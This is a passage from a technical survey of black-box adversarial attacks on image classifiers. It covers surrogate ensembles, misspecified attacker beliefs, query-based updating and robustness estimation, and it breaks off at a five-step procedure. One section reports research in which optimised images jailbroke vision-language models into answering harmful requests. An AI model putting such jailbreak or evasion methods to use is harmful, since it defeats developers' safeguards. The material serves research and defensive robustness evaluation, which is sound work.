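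They also varied the pool size from 4 to 40 models, with four per step. The success rate rose steeply up to about 20 models and slowly after that. A logarithmic law would predict some of this slowdown, since the pool doubles more than twice between 4 and 20 but only once between 20 and 40. The rest is probably because the success rate had little room left to rise, as the attack was already fooling the targets on nearly nine images out of ten.

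## When the target differs from every candidate model

An attacker can keep adding surrogates and still fail if none of them shares the target's weaknesses. Her distribution over models is then misspecified, meaning it gives little or no probability to models like the target. The law that attack success rises with the logarithm of the number of surrogates came from tests on targets that resemble the surrogates, and it may not hold for other targets.

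Testing more candidate models reduces sampling error but does not correct a misspecified distribution. Suppose a perturbation fools 80% of the models in the attacker's distribution, and she estimates this rate by testing ten of them. Her estimate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, which falls to about 1 point if she tests 1,000. But if the developer trains a kind of model outside her distribution, which the perturbation fools only 10% of the time, the larger sample makes her more certain of a rate that does not apply to the target.

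If the attacker samples too few surrogate models, her perturbation may exploit quirks of those surrogates. She can check for this by testing it on fresh draws from her distribution over models. If it fails on those, she needs more surrogates. If it works on them but fails on the target, she was either unlucky or wrong about what kind of model the target is. She can't detect this misspecification by testing on more of her own models.

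### What more surrogates can't reduce

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound on the expected loss of a transfer attack, with a separate term for each of these two problems. It uses PAC-Bayesian theory, which limits how much worse a choice can do on a whole population than on the sample used to make it. Usually the sample is data and the choice is a model, but here the sample is a set of surrogate models and the choice is an altered image $x'$.

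The attacker draws $K$ surrogates from a distribution $P_S$, while the target comes from a distribution $P_T$. Her loss is high when the attack fails. Write $\hat R_S(x')$ for the average loss on her $K$ surrogates, $R_S(x')$ for the expected loss over all of $P_S$, and $R_T(x')$ for the expected loss over $P_T$. With probability at least $1-\eta$ over the draw of the surrogates,

$$R_T(x') \le \hat R_S(x') + \Big[\max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} \hat R_S(x'+v) - \hat R_S(x')\Big] + \frac{1}{c_1} D(P_T \| P_S) + c_2\, r + e_K$$

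The terms on the right are:

- $\hat R_S(x')$, which is low if the image fools the surrogates;
- the sharpness, in square brackets, which is how much that loss can rise if the image shifts by a small vector $v$ of length up to $\rho$;
- the discrepancy $D$, which measures how differently targets and surrogates respond to images that do well on the surrogates;
- $c_2\, r$, where $r$ is the highest value of $R_S$ at which an image still counts as doing well, and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ allow a trade-off between this term and the discrepancy;
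- the confidence term $e_K$, which is the price of having only $K$ surrogates.

For an image with $d$ input values and a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the confidence term is

$$e_K = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{d}{2}\log\Big(1+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\rho^2}\Big(1+\sqrt{\frac{\log K}{d}}\Big)^2\Big) + \log\frac{K}{\eta} + \dots}{2(K-1)}}$$

where the dots stand for smaller terms. This is the only part of the bound that is sure to shrink as the attacker adds surrogates from the same distribution, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. The surrogate loss tends to grow, because one image has to fool more models. The discrepancy doesn't depend on $K$ at all. To reduce it, the attacker has to change the distribution, for instance by including kinds of model that were missing.

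The discrepancy is easiest to understand in the version based on total variation distance, for losses between 0 and 1. One can then set $c_1 = 1$ and drop the term $c_2\, r$, and the discrepancy becomes

$$D_{TV} = \sup_{x'':\, R_S(x'') \le r} \big| R_T(x'') - R_S(x'') \big|$$

This part of the bound is almost true by definition, since the gap for the attacker's own image can't exceed the largest gap for any such image. The definition of discrepancy is still useful because it shows which differences between models matter. If the same images fool the surrogates and the target, the discrepancy can be small even when the attacker's distribution gives the target's architecture zero probability. The discrepancy also depends on the loss, so surrogates can be close to the target for one kind of attack and far from it for another.

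In the version based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, $c_2$ must be at least $(e^{c_1} - 1 - c_1)/c_1$. Raising $c_1$ from 1 to 2 halves the weight on the discrepancy but raises the minimum $c_2$ from 0.72 to 2.19. This helps only if $r$ is small, meaning that the attack works very well on the surrogate population.

The bound doesn't give a usable guarantee. The attacker can't compute the discrepancy without the target, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. For images with $224 \times 224$ colour pixels, 64 surrogates and $\rho = \varepsilon$, the confidence term is also about 20, although the loss can't exceed 1. Bringing the term below 1 would take more than 26,000 surrogates.

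Zheng and colleagues instead use the discrepancy to guide their choice of surrogates. They train convolutional and transformer-like networks, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and save several checkpoints of each during training. The attacker then relies on the target having the same weaknesses as at least one of these four groups.

### Images that fool every surrogate and no other model

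*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024) reports a case in which adding surrogates didn't help. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. A jailbreak makes a model answer harmful requests that its developer wants it to refuse. The researchers tested more than 40 open models with various vision encoders, language models and training recipes. For each of three ensembles of eight models, they optimised one image against all eight. Each image jailbroke every model in its ensemble, even on requests not used to optimise it, but no model outside the ensemble. Images optimised against a single model didn't transfer either, whether or not the target had the same vision encoder or language model.

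The researchers then tested whether attacks transferred between nearly identical models. The language model Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and helpful the answers were. The score was about 87.5% on the attacked models themselves.

| How the target differed from the attacked model | Result |
|---|---|
| Same starting point, additional training data | Score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% |
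| Same model after three training epochs instead of one | About 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack |
| Same starting point, two training stages instead of one | No transfer |

Finally, they took nine of these closely related models and attacked eight at a time, with the ninth as the target. The resulting image now worked almost as well as possible on the ninth model, except when the ninth was the one with two training stages. Attacking only one or two related models worked less well than attacking eight.

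The three varied ensembles may have failed because eight surrogates were too few for such a varied population, since most of the outside models came from the same collection as the ensemble members. Their failure therefore doesn't by itself prove misspecification. The two-stage model is clearer evidence, because eight surrogates were enough for the attack to transfer to the other relatives, so their number doesn't explain why it failed on this one. A training difference that most attackers would never hear about was enough to block transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues lack a definition of "highly similar" that would have predicted this, and they don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

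These failures are compatible with the results from the same year in which images made on a dozen public encoders got GPT-4o to describe objects that weren't there. That attack only had to change what a picture seemed to show. Encoders trained to match pictures with captions have to represent cats and cars in ways that fit the same captions, so a change that makes one encoder represent a picture as a cat may well do the same to another. A jailbreak image has to influence whole sentences of answers to many different requests, and nothing in ordinary training makes two models respond alike to an image with no recognisable meaning. The two attacks have different losses, so their discrepancies in the bound also differ.

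This explanation is plausible but unproven, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't clearly understand the difference. The explanation fits their finding that sharing a vision encoder didn't help, and the earlier results on image classifiers, where targeted attacks transferred far less often than untargeted ones.

### Targets trained to resist attacks

An attacker can guess the target's architecture correctly and still be wrong about how the developer trained it. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks against an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. LGV, which collects surrogates during fine-tuning, fooled the ordinary model on 90.11% of images but the adversarially trained model on only 2.92%. A candidate set that lists only architectures therefore misses a difference in training that can greatly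 change an attack's success rate.

To see whether attackers could adapt, the researchers compared an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 surrogate with an adversarially trained one. For attacks that use several surrogates, they compared larger sets of each kind. Ordinary surrogates did better against the ordinary ResNet-50, by 35.19 percentage points averaged over the attacks. Adversarially trained surrogates did better against four adversarially trained or otherwise defended targets, by 6.42 points on average. The table gives the success rates of two of the attacks.

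| Attack and target | Ordinary surrogates | Robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| GHOST, ordinary ResNet-50 | 49.36% | 17.95% |
| GHOST, robust Swin-L | 0.53% | 8.16% |
| BASES, ordinary ResNet-50 | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| BASES, robust Swin-L | 1.26% | 12.55% |

GHOST creates variants of one network by altering some of its connections. BASES uses an ensemble and adjusts its members' weights according to the target's outputs, so it isn't a pure transfer attack. Its robust surrogates also included a Swin-B, a smaller model related to the target and trained by the same researchers. Even with these advantages, BASES failed on almost nine images out of ten. Correcting the guess about how the target was trained removes one source of failure, but the target is still hard to fool.

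Djilani and colleagues also compared the loss gradients of surrogates and targets on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets were more similar to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even when the architectures were very different. This fits the idea that the relevant distance between two models depends on the weaknesses they share.

An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is robust can use these averages to choose. Let $p$ be her belief that it is. By switching from ordinary to robust surrogates, she gains 6.42 points if she is right and loses 35.19 if the target is ordinary. The switch pays only if

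$$6.42\,p > 35.19\,(1-p), \qquad \text{that is,} \quad p > 0.85$$

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks on 181 models and also found that attackers do better when they match the defender's choice. Their averages for a surrogate of median robustness imply even higher thresholds, about 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet. So an attacker who must choose one kind of surrogate should prefer ordinary ones unless she is fairly sure the target is defended.

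Fenaux and colleagues tested whether more robust surrogates are better for attacking defended models, and concluded that the surrogate's robustness is not a significant factor. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard white-box attack. They then picked one model at random from each tenth of the ranking and used it to attack all the other defended models. Depending on the attack, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the success of the transfer was between $-0.5$ and $0.5$.

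This result is compatible with that of Djilani and colleagues, who compared robust surrogates with ordinary ones, not with each other. But it is weaker evidence than one might expect from 68 models, because only ten of them served as surrogates. With ten data points, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about $-0.2$ to $0.86$, so the experiment doesn't reveal a strong relationship but can't rule one out.

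A correlation coefficient would also miss a peak in the middle of the range, and another experiment by Fenaux and colleagues suggests there may be one. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate of median robustness raised defended targets' error rate by 9.00 points on average, compared with 7.15 for the least robust surrogate and 8.27 for the most robust. On ImageNet, however, the most robust surrogate did slightly better than the median one.

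LGV is an exception to the rule about matching. Starting from the surrogate of median robustness, it raised the error rate of ordinary CIFAR-10 targets by 85.91 points, compared with an average of 20.85 across all nine attacks. Both groups of researchers suspect that fine-tuning at a high learning rate removes the surrogate's robustness. If so, the attacker computes her attack on ordinary networks even though she started from a robust one.

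The advantage of ordinary surrogates against ordinary targets may also depend on the perturbation budget. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a plain gradient attack with a budget of 16/255. Perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary classifiers on 6.2% of images, while those made on a robust Swin-B fooled ordinary classifiers on 78.5%. The two surrogates differ in architecture as well as training, so training may not explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that attacks with this budget can succeed by damaging the image's content rather than by exploiting a shared weakness, and they use 4/255 in their main tests.

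### Weaknesses that defences share

Wang and colleagues' main claim is that defences with similar aims have similar weaknesses, so an attacker who can defeat one can defeat the others. If this is true, an attacker may need to know only the general type of defence a developer chose.

Their best evidence comes from purifiers, which try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Some blur or compress the image, while others use a diffusion model, which adds noise and then reconstructs the picture. The researchers optimised perturbations through one diffusion purifier and tested them on eight others. The average success rate was 80.4%, although this includes a test without any purifier. Over the eight purifiers alone it was 79.5%, ranging from 58.0% to 96.2%. An attack that ignored purification reached only about 16% on the same eight. (The purifiers caused errors on about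 7% of unaltered images, which accounts for a small part of these rates.)

However, the surrogate and the target in this experiment shared the same classifier, an ordinary ResNet-50, so the attacker was wrong only about the purifier in front of it. Wang and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of the purifier. They argue that a shared classifier doesn't guarantee transfer, because perturbations made through a simple averaging filter fooled DiffPure, one of the diffusion purifiers, on only 7.4% of images. Perturbations made through the diffusion surrogate fooled it on 63.6%. This shows that the choice of purifier matters, but the experiment leaves open how well the attack would work with an unknown classifier behind the purifier.

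The comparison also shows that transfer can work much better in one direction than the other. Perturbations made through the diffusion purifier worked against the averaging filter on 94.2% of images. A perturbation that survives heavy processing will often survive light processing too, so an attacker who doesn't know which purifier she faces should prefer a strong one as her surrogate. A candidate of the right general type isn't enough if it is much weaker than the target.

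Shared weaknesses were much less useful when the classifiers differed. Among four adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures, the average transfer rate was 5.8%. With full knowledge of the target, the attack worked on only 30.2% of images on average, so transferred attacks succeeded about a fifth as often. The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", is too strong for this group. Still, matching the target's training helped the attacker more than matching its architecture. Against a robust ResNet-50, robust surrogates with three other architectures succeeded on 6.8% to 7.4% of images, while an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded on 0.4%.

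Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in systems that answer questions about images, which shared a language model but had different vision encoders. Of the attacks, 6.0% to 11.8% transferred between three robust encoders, not far below the 12.8% to 13.8% that succeeded with full knowledge. At most 0.6% transferred from an ordinary encoder to a robust one. All the encoders had the same architecture, which may be why attacks on robust encoders lost so little in transfer. Wang and colleagues didn't test transfer between different types of defence, such as from an adversarially trained classifier to a purifier, so their results don't help an attacker who is wrong about the type.

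### Wrong guesses about data and features

An attacker's candidate model can also differ from the target because she lacks some of its training data or input features. Arce and colleagues tested such cases with a small Bayesian neural network that predicts a wine's quality from 11 measurements. The attacker alters the measurements to try to raise the model's expected value for the wine from about 1.4 to 3. Without an attack, the expected value is about 1.6 away from 3. The table shows how far away it was after an attack with a budget of 0.50 in $L_2$ distance.

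| What the attacker has | Error |
|---|---|
| Full knowledge | Close to zero |
| All the data, but the wrong architecture | About the same as with full knowledge |
| A third of the training data | 0.73 |
| The 7 most predictive features | 0.43 |
| The 7 least predictive features | 1.36 |

Using the wrong architecture barely weakened the attack here, unlike in the attacks from convolutional networks on transformers. This is probably because small networks trained on the same few measurements learn similar functions, so the result is weak evidence about large image models. Missing data weakened the attack more. Arce and colleagues describe even the attack with the seven least predictive features as reasonably effective, but it covered only about 15% of the distance to the attacker's goal.

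Part of the loss from missing features comes from a lack of control rather than a wrong belief. An attacker whose model has only seven of the target's eleven features has no reason to change the other four. In a linear model with weights $w$, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can shift the prediction by at most $\varepsilon \|w\|_2$. If she can change only a subset $S$ of the features, the limit falls to $\varepsilon \|w_S\|_2$. Even if she knows every weight exactly, she can achieve at most $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 89%, of the full effect when her seven features carry 80% of the squared weight, and 45% when they carry 20%.

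Each attacker in these experiments acts on a single wrong guess, so the experiments don't test the mixture formula that Arce and colleagues propose. For example, an attacker unsure about the features could have optimised one perturbation against models with different feature sets. It is unknown whether that would have reduced the errors in the table.

Arce and colleagues also describe an attack that fell short for reasons unrelated to misspecification. The target was a Bayesian linear regression with two features, fitted to ten synthetic data points, and the attacker knew everything about it. She wanted to make the model less certain by quadrupling the variance of its prediction without changing the mean. With a budget of 1, she couldn't reach this goal for a point among the training data.

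This follows from the formula for the variance, $\sigma^2 + x^\top \Lambda^{-1} x$, where $\sigma^2 = 1$ is the noise in the data, which the attacker can't influence, and the second term is the model's uncertainty about its own weights. With $n$ training points of the kind used here, the second term is roughly $\|x\|^2/(n+1)$. To raise the total from about 1 to about 4, the attacker needs $\|x\|^2 \approx 3(n+1)$. This means moving the input by more than 5 units for ten training points, which is far outside the data, and by about 45 units for 700 points.

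## Using queries to update beliefs about the target

An attacker who can send inputs to the target doesn't have to rely on her first guess. Suppose she sends an input $q$ and the target returns an answer $r$. Bayes' rule turns her weights $w_a$ on the candidate architectures into new ones:

$$w_a' = \frac{w_a\, p(r \mid q, a)}{\sum_b w_b\, p(r \mid q, b)}, \qquad p(r \mid q, a) = \int p(r \mid q, a, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid a, \mathcal{D})\, d\theta$$

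The likelihood $p(r \mid q, a)$ is the probability that a target with architecture $a$ would give this answer.

If the target returns only a label, the attacker can estimate the likelihood under each architecture as the share of networks sampled from its posterior that give the same label. Suppose she gives weight 0.7 to a residual network and 0.3 to a transformer, and 90% of her residual networks but only 30% of her transformers label $q$ a cat. If the target doesn't label it a cat, multiplying each weight by its likelihood gives $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$ and $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, so the new weights are 0.25 and 0.75. She gains no information about the target from an image that all candidate networks label the same way.

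The target's answers all come from the same parameters, so after several queries, a candidate's likelihood is the share of its sampled networks that match every answer. Multiplying the shares for single answers would treat the answers as independent and could overstate the evidence. But with enough queries, the attacker may find that none of her samples matches every answer, which gives every candidate a likelihood of zero.

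With scores, this happens at the first query, because no sampled network will reproduce the target's scores to the last decimal. She has to allow for some error, for instance with

$$p(r \mid q, m) \propto \exp\!\big(-\|r - f_m(q)\|^2 / 2\tau^2\big)$$

where $f_m(q)$ is the score that model $m$ gives, and $\tau$ is the typical difference she expects between the target and a good candidate. Suppose the target's score is 0.70 and two candidates predict 0.65 and 0.50. With $\tau = 0.1$, the answer favours the closer candidate by a factor of 6.5. With $\tau = 1$ the factor is 1.02, and with $\tau = 0.01$ it is about $10^{81}$. If $\tau$ is too small, a single query makes her practically certain of the nearest candidate, even if the target is none of them.

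### What a query is worth

A query has value if the answer leads to a better attack. In the notation used earlier, where $s_m(\delta)$ is 1 if perturbation $\delta$ fools model $m$, the value is

$$V(q) = \sum_r p(r \mid q)\, \max_\delta \sum_m p(m \mid q, r)\, s_m(\delta) \;-\; \max_\delta \sum_m p(m)\, s_m(\delta)$$

In the three-classifier example with beliefs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the attacker can find out whether the target is C by querying the point $(1.3, 0.6)$, which only C gets wrong. Knowing this raises her overall probability of success from 0.8 to 1. She can also find out whether the target is B by querying $(0.6, -0.1)$, which only B gets wrong, but knowing that leaves her overall probability of success at 0.8.

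The query about B reduces the attacker's uncertainty more, yielding 0.88 bits of information on average, compared with 0.72 for the query about C. An attacker who picked queries by information alone would therefore choose the query about B, even though it is worthless.

Attack attempts are also queries. If the attacker can see the result and try again, she should start with the diagonal step, which fools A and B. It works with probability 0.8, and if it fails she knows the target is C, so she needs 1.2 queries on average. Starting with the query about C, which also works as an attack if the target is C, would take 1.8 on average. Separate probing makes more sense when a failed attack could alert the owner, or when she can use what she learns on many inputs.

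### Identifying the target before the attack

In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023), the attacker probes the target with 200 unaltered natural images, compares its outputs with those of her surrogates, and attacks the most similar surrogate. If she has 1,000 images to attack, the probe adds only 0.2 queries per image.

The paper scores the resulting attacks on a scale where zero matches a benchmark black-box attack. The best surrogate for each target scored between 0.34 and 0.52, and a random one between $-0.72$ and $-0.12$. Choosing the surrogate by similarity gave positive scores for all but one attack method, though the scores stayed well below those of the best surrogate. The paper suggests that similarity may not be enough because it selects the same surrogate for every image. Models that agree on natural images may also have different weaknesses.

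Labels alone can reveal a model's origin. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) describes an attack that tries to identify the public model from which a developer built a service. The attacker sends pairs of inputs and counts how often both get the same label. According to the paper, a random classifier produces a counted match with probability at most one half, so seven matches rule one out at the 1% level. This is a significance test, but the attacker could also use the matches to update her beliefs by Bayes' rule if she knew how often each candidate would produce them.

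### Searching over ensemble weights

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, introduced BASES, the attack whose ensemble weights depend on the target's answers. It works as follows:

1. Give all surrogates equal weight, compute a perturbation that minimises their weighted loss, and query the target with the result.
2. If the attack fails, pick one surrogate and compute two new perturbations, one with its weight slightly higher and one with it slightly lower.
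3. Query the target with both, keep the weights that gave the lower loss on the target, and move on to another surrogate.

The main tests were targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, with perturbations limited to 16/255 and at most 50 queries per image. With 20 surrogates, BASES succeeded on 95.9% of images against VGG-19, using 3.0 queries on average, and on 99.4% against DenseNet-121, using 1.8. With 10 surrogates, it reached 98% against DenseNet-121. With four, all three targets were hard to attack, although the success rate rose quickly with more queries. BASES also changed the top label from Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, for 91 of 100 images, with perturbations limited to 12/255 and 2.9 queries on average.

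The averages are low in large part because the first query, which uses equal weights and involves no learning, already succeeded on 54% of images against VGG-19 and 75.5% against DenseNet-121. BASES also uses extra computation to save queries, and one query with 20 surrogates takes about 18 seconds on a graphics card from 2018.

Better weights may account for little of the later improvement. Each of the 20 surrogates starts with weight 0.05, and each update changes one weight by 0.005. Fifty queries allow about 24 updates, so most weights end within roughly 10% of their starting value. Cai and colleagues found that update sizes between 0.001 and 0.02 worked about equally well. Their algorithm also seems to continue from the current perturbation, so each update would add ten gradient steps on the surrogates. The attacker may succeed mainly because she optimises for longer and tries several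 images.

The label-only version supports this. Without scores, BASES can't compare two queries, so the attacker tunes the weights on VGG-19 as a stand-in, saves the images, and tries them on the real target until one works. The real target's outputs don't affect the weights, yet the attack eventually succeeded on almost every image against five of six targets. Against the sixth, a vision transformer, the success rate rose from 18% to 63%.

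BASES raises a surrogate's weight if attacking that surrogate harder lowers the target's loss, not if it predicted the target's answers well, so the weights aren't probabilities. It also restarts the search from equal weights for every image, although the target remains the same.

Suppose the target in the three-classifier example is A and returns scores, and the attacker searches over weights for the average score. With equal weights, A and C cancel, and she moves the input to $(0.6, -0.4)$. The target's score of 0.6 rules out B, which would have given $-0.4$. She then adds 0.1 to A's weight and rescales, which gives weights of 0.39, 0.30 and 0.30 for A, B and C. After the new step, the score would be 0.31 if the target were A and 0.89 if it were C, so a Bayesian attacker who saw 0.31 would be certain that the target is A. The weight search takes two more increases and stops as soon as the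 attack works, at weights of about 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

### Uncertainty about the loss

In Bayesian optimisation, the attacker treats the target's loss $f(x)$ on an altered image $x$ as an unknown function and keeps a probability distribution over that function, without trying to identify the target model. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) was an early attempt to use this method when queries are scarce. The usual distribution is a Gaussian process, in which the values at any set of images are jointly Gaussian, and a kernel $k(x, x')$ specifies how closely the values at two images are related.

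Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, use a surrogate's loss $f'$ as the prior mean, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$. After $T$ queries, the expected loss is

$$\mu_T(x) = \lambda f'(x) + \mathbf{k}_T(x)^\top \mathbf{K}_T^{-1}\big(\mathbf{y}_T - \lambda \mathbf{y}'_T\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{y}_T$ and $\mathbf{y}'_T$ contain the target's and the surrogate's losses on the queried images, $\mathbf{K}_T$ contains the kernel values between those images, and $\mathbf{k}_T(x)$ contains the kernel values between $x$ and each queried image. The second term corrects the surrogate's loss at $x$ using its errors on the queried images. If $\lambda = 1$ and the surrogate's loss is 0.6 too high on the only image queried so far, the estimate falls by 0.3 for an image whose correlation with the queried one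 is one half. The attacker next queries an image with high expected loss or high remaining uncertainty.

Cheng and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the search falls short. The bound is proportional to $\|f - \lambda f'\|$, a distance between functions that depends on the kernel. If $f$ and $f'$ have equal norms and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$, then

$$\|f - \lambda f'\|^2 = \|f\|^2\,(1 - 2\lambda c + \lambda^2)$$

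Using the surrogate at full strength, $\lambda = 1$, reduces the distance only if $c > \tfrac{1}{2}$. The best choice is $\lambda = c$, which never makes the bound worse. The attacker doesn't know $c$, so after each query she picks the $\lambda$ under which the target's answers are most probable.

The table shows untargeted attacks with at most 1,000 queries. Query counts are averages over successful attacks and include ten random queries at the start.

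| Prior mean | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($\lambda = 0$) | 99.6%, 83 queries | 89.2%, 169 queries | 77.5%, 219 queries |
| Surrogate at full strength ($\lambda = 1$) | 99.9%, 16 queries | 60.8%, 186 queries | 43.9%, 223 queries |
| Fitted $\lambda$ | 100%, 15 queries | 91.4%, 115 queries | 83.6%, 189 queries |

The fitted $\lambda$ was about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet by the fifth iteration. This agrees with the calculation above, since trusting the surrogate fully helped on CIFAR-10 and did great harm on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the median was 11 queries, so for at least half of the images the first query chosen after the random ones worked.

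The coefficient measures how useful the surrogate is, and the target's responses update it. It isn't the probability that the surrogate is the target, since it can be 0.4 for a surrogate that is certainly a different model. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Bayesian Adversarial Attack with Transferable Priors*, also combine Bayesian optimisation with transfer attacks, but search a space with fewer dimensions than the image.

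### Training one network to imitate the target

Ma, Chen and Yong (2020), in *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, used data from many known networks to learn the starting parameters of one network, the "Simulator". They attacked 14 to 16 known networks with Bandits, a query-based attack, and recorded the queries and answers. They then trained the Simulator so that, after fine-tuning on 50 pairs of queries to one network, it could predict that network's answers to the next 50 pairs.

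In an attack, the target answers the first ten pairs of queries and every fifth pair after that. The Simulator answers the rest, and the attacker keeps fine-tuning it on the target's latest answers. The paper's abstract claims a reduction in queries of "several orders of magnitude", but its results section reports up to a factor of two compared with Bandits. A much larger reduction would be surprising, since the target still answers at least a fifth of the queries.

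Training on other networks accounts for only a small part of this saving. Against a PyramidNet on CIFAR-10, under an $L_2$ budget, Bandits used 151 queries on average and the Simulator used 92. The same procedure used 105 with an untrained network in place of the Simulator, so 46 of the 59 queries saved came from fine-tuning on the target's outputs. Training on other networks helped more with the hardest image, reducing the number of queries from 1,470 to 834.

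Cai and colleagues compared BASES with the Simulator on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. In a targeted attack on a ResNeXt-101, BASES needed 2.0 queries on average, while the Simulator needed 2,558.

### The full Bayesian update

Arce and colleagues don't test their suggestion that an attacker refine her weights on candidate models from the target's outputs. No published attack appears to carry out such an update. Recent work updates other things:

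- *Contract And Conquer* (2026) trains one surrogate on the target's answers to images close to the one under attack, attacks that surrogate, and repeats the process.
- *GRAPE* (2026) updates a Gaussian process over the target's loss, with up to 2,000 queries per attack.
- CGAttack and MCGAttack, which *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) reviews, learn from surrogates how to generate perturbations and then adapt to the target with queries.

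Yang and colleagues do change the surrogates from step to step, but without using the target's answers.

An attacker could build the full update from existing parts. To fit $\lambda$, Cheng and colleagues compute how probable the target's answers are given a surrogate's loss. The attacker could compute this probability for each candidate, multiply it by the candidate's weight, and rescale. The kernel would also account for correlations between a candidate's errors on similar images, which the simple formula with $\tau$ leaves out.

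Updating beliefs from queries could save little against ordinary classifiers, where BASES often succeeds within two queries. Failed attacks can also give strong evidence that the target is adversarially trained, but acting on that evidence may add little to the attacker's success rate. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, the LGV attack failed on 9.89% of images against an ordinary target and on 97.08% against a robust one. If the attacker starts with a belief of 0.5 that the target is robust, one failure raises it to 0.91, and a second failure on an unrelated image raises it to 0.99. That is enough to justify switching to robust surrogates, but with the average gains and losses from those tests, the switch would raise her expected success rate by only about 3 points after one failure and 6 after two.

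## Estimating black-box robustness from simulated attacks

The owner of a model can simulate these attackers to estimate how often the model would fail against someone who doesn't know it. The owner assumes what the attacker believes, draws surrogates from that belief, computes perturbations on them, and counts how many fool the real model. Let $\mathrm{Att}_\varepsilon(x, y, S)$ be the altered input that a given attack algorithm computes on a surrogate set $S$ within the budget $\varepsilon$. The expected attack success on a target $f$ is then

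$$\mathrm{ASR}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \mathbb{E}_{S \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(\mathrm{Att}_\varepsilon(x, y, S)) \ne y\}\big]$$

where $p$ is the attacker's belief and the outer average runs over inputs that $f$ classifies correctly before the attack. The black-box robustness of $f$ is $1 - \mathrm{ASR}(f)$. It depends on the attack algorithm, the budget and the belief as well as on the model, so a figure means little unless all three come with it.

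A researcher may instead want to know how well an attack works on a population of models, such as image classifiers in general. The researcher can then use held-out targets to estimate the average of $\mathrm{ASR}(f)$ over that population.

### Robust accuracy and certificates

White-box robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, so it doesn't depend on what any attacker knows. Djilani and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard for the usual budgets, even for a network with a single layer. Testers therefore run strong attacks and count the inputs that the model still gets right. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might fool the model on more of them. A certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer on a given input, so the share of inputs that are both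 classified correctly and certified is a lower bound.

Suppose a model has such certificates for 30% of its inputs, answers 45% correctly under the best white-box attack, and answers 90% correctly under a simulated transfer attack. Its robust accuracy is then between 30% and 45%. The 90% doesn't narrow this range because it applies only to attackers with the assumed belief and algorithm.

The mistakes that a model makes without any attack also lower its robust accuracy. If an attack reduces a model's accuracy from 80% to 60% without correcting any mistakes, it has fooled the model on a quarter of the inputs that the model originally got right.

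Djilani and colleagues also suggest using white-box robustness as a proxy for black-box robustness, because defences built to withstand AutoAttack also resisted black-box attacks well. The owner would then not need to simulate black-box attacks. But they found diminishing returns among the best defences, and architecture and size made little difference within a family of defences. The proxy therefore seems better for separating defended models from undefended ones than for ranking the strongest.

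### Why a low success rate doesn't show that a model is safe

The assumed belief may be wrong. For example, BASES fooled the robust Swin-L about ten times as often with robust surrogates as with ordinary ones, so an owner who simulated attacks with only ordinary surrogates would have badly underestimated the danger. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) computed adversarial examples on a convolutional network trained on MNIST. On average, each example fooled 8% of 100 other convolutional networks but 74% of 100 random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees. A tester with only convolutional networks would likewise have thought the attack fairly harmless.

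The simulated attack may also be weak or faulty, as in the evaluations that made Bayesian networks look robust until Feng and colleagues fixed the code. The expected success is an average over attackers, so a low value can hide a few who succeed often. If one in ten attackers draws a surrogate set that works on 90% of inputs and the others achieve nothing, the average is 9%.

Even a correct average can understate the danger, because real attackers choose their inputs and can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01 and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success.

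Wang and colleagues warn that the common test, with one ordinary surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255, can also overestimate how well attacks transfer. A simulated success rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on a real attacker's success rate.

### Running the simulation

Guidance on evaluating black-box attacks starts with the threat model. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya and colleagues (2023) classify attackers by how detailed the target's feedback is, whether they can query the target interactively, and the quality and quantity of their auxiliary data. When they sorted published attacks this way, they found stronger baselines that cast doubt on earlier claims of state-of-the-art performance. A robustness estimate should therefore use the strongest attack available under the chosen threat model, even if it was designed for a different one.

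The procedure then has five steps:

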